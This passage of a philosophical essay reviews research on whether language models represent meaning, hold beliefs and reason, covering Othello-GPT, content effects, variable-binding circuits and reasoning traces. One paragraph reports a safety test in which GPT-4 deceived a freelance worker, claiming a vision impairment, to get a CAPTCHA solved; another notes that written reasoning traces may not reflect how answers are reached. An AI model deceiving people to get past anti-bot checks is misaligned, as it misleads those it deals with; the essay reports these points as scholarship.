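Correcting an error by changing the model's internal state is better evidence, but it requires already having a theory of what that state is supposed to track. Without one, there is no reason to call the state's value wrong. Millière and Buckner describe this procedure but report no result for it.

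Bender and Koller accept that models learn some grammar, so even a complete success here would not count against their view. They would need to see a representation of something outside language. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a candidate that researchers at Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One pattern of activation responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a functional counterpart of having a concept. The pattern carries information and affects behaviour, but the model had access to images, so the finding does not test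 what a model can learn from text alone.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a cleaner case. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this transformer only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. According to Millière and Buckner, later researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations with simple probes. When they changed the activations to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner think the model appears to have a "world model" in a minimal sense, an internal structure that mirrors some domain and that the system relies on to succeed.

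Othello-GPT is in much the same position as the octopus, except that it receives moves instead of messages and the hidden situation is a board. It shows that form can carry enough information to reconstruct a situation the model never sees. Jacob Andreas has a general argument for why prediction might encourage such reconstruction, which Millière and Buckner explain with the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Encoding "prime numbers" takes less effort than remembering the list, and a model may likewise predict text more efficiently if it encodes what produced the text. Othello is a very favourable case, though, because the moves completely determine the board, while text about the world leaves most things out and contains plenty of mistakes and lies. Bender and Koller could also accept the result and still deny that the model has learned meaning as they define it, since a board position is not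 a communicative intent.

Later work suggests that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate local rules that sometimes conflict but together produce reliable predictions. Millière and Buckner also see no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a winning path, although other researchers have found signs of looking ahead in a chess-playing transformer and in language models. The experiments on flipped squares still show that the model uses its encoding of the board, but they no longer suggest that it has a single consistent grasp of the game. Beckmann and Queloz expect large language models to have a similar mixture of sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts, and recommend asking which handles a given task. This fits Buckner's advice to test one capacity at a time.

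### Buckner's theory of content

All these tests depend on a theory of what a state is supposed to track. Many philosophers base this on the state's history. Fred Dretske, for example, holds that a state's content depends on the history that gave it its function. Millière and Mollo similarly appeal to selection during post-training.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that a mental state represents what the agent's own error correction is making it a better indicator of. Suppose a frog snaps at a bee, gets stung and becomes a little less likely to snap at bees. The state that triggers its snapping is then about flies, even before the frog can reliably tell flies from bees, because correction is making that state a better indicator of flies. Buckner designed the theory for accounts of the mind as a system that constantly makes predictions, and applied it to disputes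 about what animals represent.

During training, an algorithm corrects a language model's errors, first to improve its predictions of text and then to make it give answers that people prefer. After training, as Millière and Buckner note, the weights stay frozen, and most designs have no long-term memory the model can edit. If content requires a continuing tendency to improve, the states of a released chatbot may not be about anything, even if the same states were about something during training. This seems odd, but someone who thinks minds must be able to learn might accept it.

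One could soften the result by noting that a model can adapt within a conversation and often revises an answer when a user points out a mistake. But the revision is lost when the conversation ends, and it may not make the internal state more reliable next time. One could also count the developers who retrain the model as part of the system, but then the error correction is hardly the agent's own. Millière and Buckner do not apply the theory to frozen models. Mollo and Millière's account avoids the problem, because a model's history does not change when training stops. The two co-authors' theories may therefore conflict over whether a chatbot represents anything.

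### Belief, agency and consciousness

A system could have representations without having beliefs. The strongest case for plainly attributing beliefs to language models comes from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), whose argument Millière and Buckner report but do not endorse. People reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they naturally say that a language model has answered one. Cappelen and Dever think this gives us good initial reason to believe that the model has answered, even before we examine its internal workings. They argue that answering makes sense as an action only if the answerer has suitable beliefs and intentions, so we have the same initial reason to attribute those to the model.

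But if answering a question requires fairly stable beliefs, evidence that a model's beliefs are unstable is a reason to doubt that it answers questions in the full sense. As Millière and Buckner observed in 2024, a model may give accurate facts about birds when prompted to act as a bird scientist, and claim that birds are robots when prompted to act as a conspiracy theorist. An actor playing both roles could do the same, but would still have opinions of their own. Researchers have had trouble finding a model's opinions by examining its internals. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and the probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements from their training set.

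The evidence on agency is also mixed. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think many systems built around language models arguably qualify. But they think the agency of these systems is still very limited, and that most pursue goals their designers set. Their 2024 paper describes a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was one, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. Millière and Buckner say this resembles an intention to deceive, but they call it an anecdote and note that the goal came from people.

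Ordinary people are more willing than most experts on consciousness to say that language models are conscious. In a survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more tended to attribute more. This is a problem for Cappelen and Dever if everyday attributions are supposed to need no further justification. They could reply that people are good at recognising public acts, such as answering a question, but that consciousness is not a public act.

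Millière and Buckner describe two kinds of reason for the emerging consensus that current models are probably not conscious. Some experts think consciousness depends on the processes of living, metabolising bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that combines information from different parts of the system. Engineers might add those features, and David Chalmers thinks they could do so within a decade.

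Chen and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. If it does, current models probably understand nothing, however good their representations are. Semantic competence, as Millière and Buckner define it, does not require consciousness.

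## Do language models reason?

Philosophers disagree about what reasoning is even in people, and some of their definitions rule out language models whatever experiments show. Millière and Buckner therefore assess the models against several standards. The strictest requires the thinker to appreciate why the premises support the conclusion. The most lenient is one Buckner developed for animals.

### Strict and lenient standards

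Paul Boghossian proposed the "taking condition" in 2014. To infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. If the thought of rain merely triggers the thought of wet streets, the thinker hasn't inferred anything. Accounts of this kind often also require beliefs and conscious aims. Under those that do, a model without beliefs could not reason, however many problems it solved.

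The taking condition has a well-known problem, which Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, traces to Lewis Carroll. If "taking" means believing that the premises support the conclusion, this belief acts as an extra premise, and the thinker then needs another belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Melis suggests replacing the belief with a feeling of being right, which guides the thinker but isn't a claim. Animals could meet this version of the condition, but it does less to support the view that language models reason, at least if such feelings have to be conscious.

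Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018) describe a "bare inferential transition", a step between representations that can happen unconsciously and doesn't require the thinker to appreciate anything. The representations must have parts arranged like those of a sentence, and the step must follow a logical rule that is meant to preserve truth and applies to any subject. Modus ponens, which leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is such a rule.

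Nicholas Shea (2023) draws a broader distinction between content-specific computations, which work only for particular contents, and general ones, which apply the same procedure to any content. A model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is using a content-specific computation. Shea's distinction leaves out the requirements about logic and sentence-like format, and Millière and Buckner rely on it most when they weigh the evidence.

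The boundary between reasoning and other processes may not be sharp. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) argues for a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Buckner had described the problem in animal research in 2011, when he wrote that psychologists were increasingly unsure how to apply their old distinction between cognition and "mere association".

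### Buckner's lower bound

In "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (listed on PhilPeople under both 2017 and 2019), Buckner asks how little a creature can do and still count as inferring. He argues against "classical inferentialists", who hold that no creature without language can make a rational inference. He grants that some sophisticated kinds of thinking about one's own thinking need language, but denies that practical decisions do.

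Buckner's argument starts from Donald Davidson's idea that a practical inference is fundamentally a judgement about categories. An agent decides what to do by classing an option as the kind of thing that suits its goal. Psychologists have long studied how people and animals categorise by similarity, comparing a new case with familiar ones. An agent can do this without stating a rule or knowing which features determined its judgement. Buckner links this to John Locke's view that we can intuitively grasp a rational connection between two thoughts.

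Not every reaction to a similarity is rational, so Buckner adds two conditions. The comparison must depend on how the agent represents its goal and its options, so that its own reasons explain what it does. The features it compares must also fit its environment, so that options that seem suitable usually are. Buckner argues that some animals have some control over these judgements even though they can't explain them. Kever (2017), in *Do animals think rationally?*, quotes him as saying that they have a "subjective, internal signal regarding their confidence" in a judgement and can use it to choose between options.

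Buckner gives the example of lions, which normally leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull. Lions in the Selous Game Reserve have reportedly learned that giraffes can get stuck or trip in a sandy river bed, which makes them suitable prey there. A simple association between giraffes and danger would keep the lions away everywhere. On Buckner's account, the lions correctly class a giraffe in sand with vulnerable animals, since its poor footing makes it easier to kill. But a field observation can't rule out a narrower association between giraffes in sand and easy meals.

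Melis describes more controlled evidence. In a 2004 experiment by Josep Call, apes saw a reward go behind a screen that hid two cups, and then saw that one cup was empty. Many immediately chose the other cup without checking it. Other experiments test animals' confidence. Animals learn to pick one symbol for a dense pattern and another for a sparse one, and they get a time-out for mistakes. When the experimenters add a third symbol that lets them skip the trial, the animals use it selectively in borderline cases.

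Millière and Buckner argue that to meet this standard, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of its internal encodings, rather than just activating memorised responses. The procedures need not be logical, and the encodings need not be sentence-like. This standard is lower than the one Buckner set for animals, which also included the agent's goal and its sense of confidence. A model that met the lower standard would have the kind of computation that inference requires, but it might still lack the lion's reasons for using it.

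### Content effects

Subject matter affects whether people accept an argument, even though it doesn't affect whether the argument is logically valid. Many people accept the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept that all students read, some readers are professors, and so some students are professors. Both arguments are invalid, because the readers in the second premise may not be students. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

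Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). The 2024 version of their study covers Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all from 2022 and 2023. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people.

The easiest task was completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models did well, and content did not significantly affect their accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, both did better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not, mainly because they tended to accept any believable conclusion.

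The hardest task was a puzzle invented by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. People do better with a realistic rule, such as that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21, when the cards show drinks and ages. In the new experiment, people did no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules only. The models generally did better than the people. They also did better on realistic rules than on other rules, though for two of the five models this difference was only marginally significant.

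On the first two tasks, people and models tended to do worse on the same problems, and models were less confident on problems that took people longer. But they made different mistakes on the card puzzle. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made that mistake less often and were more likely to choose a card that the rule doesn't apply to.

The shared bias doesn't show that models have a general rule, because a system with only associations would be biased too. Arguments made of nonsense words are a better test, since there are no beliefs to rely on. The PaLM models were fairly sensitive to whether such arguments were valid, but Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 tended to classify them all as valid.

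Under Buckner's lower bound, a content effect need not be a fault. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that relying on believability may help people draw accurate conclusions in familiar situations, and help models predict text that is mostly true. This would be the kind of fit with an environment that Buckner has in mind. They also raise the possibility that models simply copied human mistakes from their training text, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

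### Inside the network

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) looked directly for a general rule. They trained a small transformer (37.8 million parameters) on short programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the model then had to give the value of z. Each program had 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, and the answer lay up to four steps away. They generated 500,000 programs and kept 49,000 for the final test.

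At first the network learned only that the answer is a number, and got about 12% right. It then began relying on the numbers in the first two lines, where the answer often was, and accuracy jumped to 56%. Much later, accuracy rose above 99.9%. To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran the network on a copy of a program with a different starting number, and transplanted selected activations from that run into the original one. If the answer switched to the new number, the transplanted part was carrying the value. This let them follow the value from line to line along the chain of assignments. They also found separate parts of the activations for numbers and for variable names. Swapping these parts changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for variable names.

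Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of a general computation, since the method works for any letters and numbers. The case shows that a transformer can learn such a procedure from examples, without an engineer building it in. They leave open whether the procedure is a bare inferential transition, because the network's encodings may not be sentence-like.

The result has limits. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the network could follow a chain of ten steps. For four-step chains, the transplants could trace the value only part of the way, though the network still answered correctly. The network also kept its shortcut, using the early rule when the answer was on the first line and the general method only where that rule failed. The shortcut works for any letters and numbers too, so generality isn't enough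 to make a procedure good reasoning; the procedure has to follow the connections that determine the answer.

This network was not a language model and had not been trained on ordinary text. For models that were, Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study of syllogisms, arguments like the one about students. Kim and colleagues found a circuit, a small part of the network, that handles syllogisms regardless of their content. World knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit, particularly when it conflicts with the logical conclusion. If that is right, some content effects are performance failures by a model that is competent at syllogisms. This is better evidence for the charitable reading than a comparison of human and machine scores, because it identifies the interference inside the model.

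### Altered problems and new mathematics

The main sceptical alternative is that models can handle only cases close to their training examples. Statisticians call this interpolation, and contrast it with extrapolation to cases where the training data give little or no support.

To test this, researchers make small changes to familiar problems. A model may correctly answer whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, but fail when someone changes the question. Millière and Buckner cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which performance collapsed after changes that people find trivial. These failures suggest that the models had learned the usual wording of the puzzles better than their structure. They are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Kim's finding also offers another explanation for some of them, since a familiar answer could override a general procedure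 that the model has.

The strongest evidence on the other side now comes from mathematics. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists assumed in many other results, is the claim that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, with a machine-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the proof in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input.

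Claude could not have copied this answer from its training text, where the usual assumption was that no such algorithm existed. A sceptic can reply that Claude combined known techniques, each close to something in the training data. That may be true, but the same is true of much human mathematics. Whether a case counts as interpolation depends on which similarities one allows. If refuting a central hypothesis of the field counts, then the fact that a model interpolates is no longer a reason to deny that it reasons.

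The result shows much less about how the model found the algorithm. It doesn't show whether the model relied mostly on general procedures, or whether it thought its steps were justified, as Boghossian would require. A model can also make a mathematical discovery and still get an altered riddle wrong, so researchers need to test whether the older failures persist in current models.

### Written reasoning

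The most advanced models write out a "reasoning trace" before they answer. This improves their results and lets them solve problems that require too many sequential steps for a single pass through the network. In a 2022 study by Kojima and colleagues, adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems.

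Millière and Buckner warn against reading the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. They cite 2025 work by Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues, who found that the logical validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces.

Buckner discusses a possible explanation in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft chapter that cites work up to 2024. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained Llama models to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. With filler, the models reached 94–100% accuracy on two sets of artificial problems that they could not solve without it. The extra tokens apparently let the models do more hidden computation, regardless of the tokens' content.

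In an example from Melis, Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams did play each other, so the premise supports the conclusion, but Sam dislikes Real Madrid and would have concluded the same from almost anything. Likewise, if a model gives the same answer after a sound trace and a nonsensical one, its answer does not depend on the reasoning in the trace. Its hidden computation could still be general and well suited to the problem.

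These results show that a model can reach its answer without relying on the content of its trace, but not that models usually do. A model trained to use dots may work differently from one trained on valid steps. A more direct test is to change one step of an ordinary trace and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

### The case against calling it reasoning

In May 2026, before the result on 3-SAT, Millière and Buckner concluded that the case that language models reason is "somewhat tenuous" on demanding accounts, which require beliefs and endorsement. On naturalistic accounts, they found "increasingly suggestive" evidence that the models can meet the standard in principle, if not in practice.

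Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, rejects the word altogether. Højer takes reasoning to be thinking about something logically and systematically, and describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. Nothing in its training guarantees that the model will treat logically equivalent questions alike, so any apparent logic is a regularity picked up from the data. Højer proposes two measures of how far a model falls short. For every change t that preserves the logic of a context,

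V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where V is the distance between the two distributions. A small ε means that irrelevant changes hardly affect the predictions. And where a rule such as modus ponens leads from x to y,

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

so that a small δ means the model nearly always draws the conclusion.

The kernel describes what goes into a model and what comes out, but not what happens in between. It fits both the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained and an enormous table of stored answers, since each is a function from contexts to probabilities. It therefore can't show that a model lacks a general procedure.

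Højer is right that next-token training doesn't guarantee consistency, but Buckner's lower bound doesn't require it. The bound allows rules of thumb that work in the agent's environment and sometimes fail outside it. People also violate Højer's first condition whenever a believable conclusion sways them. A definition that requires logical thinking would exclude Buckner's lions and count much ordinary human thought as defective.

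This dispute is partly about words. Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference" in its statistical sense, which covers any prediction from data, while Buckner treats inference as something that has to be shown. The measures are still useful to both. A model whose ε stayed small across unfamiliar problems would be a good candidate for having the general procedures that Buckner's standard requires, while a large ε would support the sceptics.

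### Inner speech

Buckner's draft is more sceptical about language models on their own than the joint survey is. Although he is optimistic about deep learning, he writes that speculation about the intelligence or rationality of language models has always seemed to him "misplaced". He calls models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, "agent smoothies" because they blend the writing of millions of people with different views. They lack lasting memories, stable goals and a workspace for imagining new situations. He allows that this description may not fit later, modified systems.

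These are largely the things the survey left out of Buckner's lower bound. He proposes to supply them from other modules and to give the language model the job that inner speech does in people. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought children first talk to themselves aloud, for instance to remember the steps in tying a shoe, and gradually turn this into silent speech that guides attention and planning. A language model could similarly describe a problem in words, break a goal into steps and pass instructions to the rest of the system.

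Buckner gives several early examples. In 2022 Google researchers built a robot system called Inner Monologue, in which separate modules described the scene and reported whether an action had succeeded, all in plain English. The language model used these reports to plan the next step. When a block was too heavy to lift, the system generated a new goal of finding a lighter one. In 2023 a system called Tree of Thoughts had GPT-4 propose several partial solutions to a problem, judge them and continue with the promising ones. On a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, the system succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone.

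Such a system comes closer to the animal standard, because it compares options against a goal and responds to signs of success or failure. In these examples, however, people still set the original task and designed the loop. Buckner also discusses "autotelic" agents, which invent their own goals. One came up with tasks such as cooking a vegetarian meal in a simulated kitchen, but the kitchen consisted entirely of text.

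Buckner doesn't think reasoning requires inner speech. Some people report almost none, and although they do worse on rhyming and verbal memory tasks, they seem about as good as other people at switching between tasks. He also leaves open whether a system's other modules could understand the language model's words well enough for their exchanges with it to count as reasoning. If they couldn't, he thinks the system would need more modules to monitor and control its thinking.
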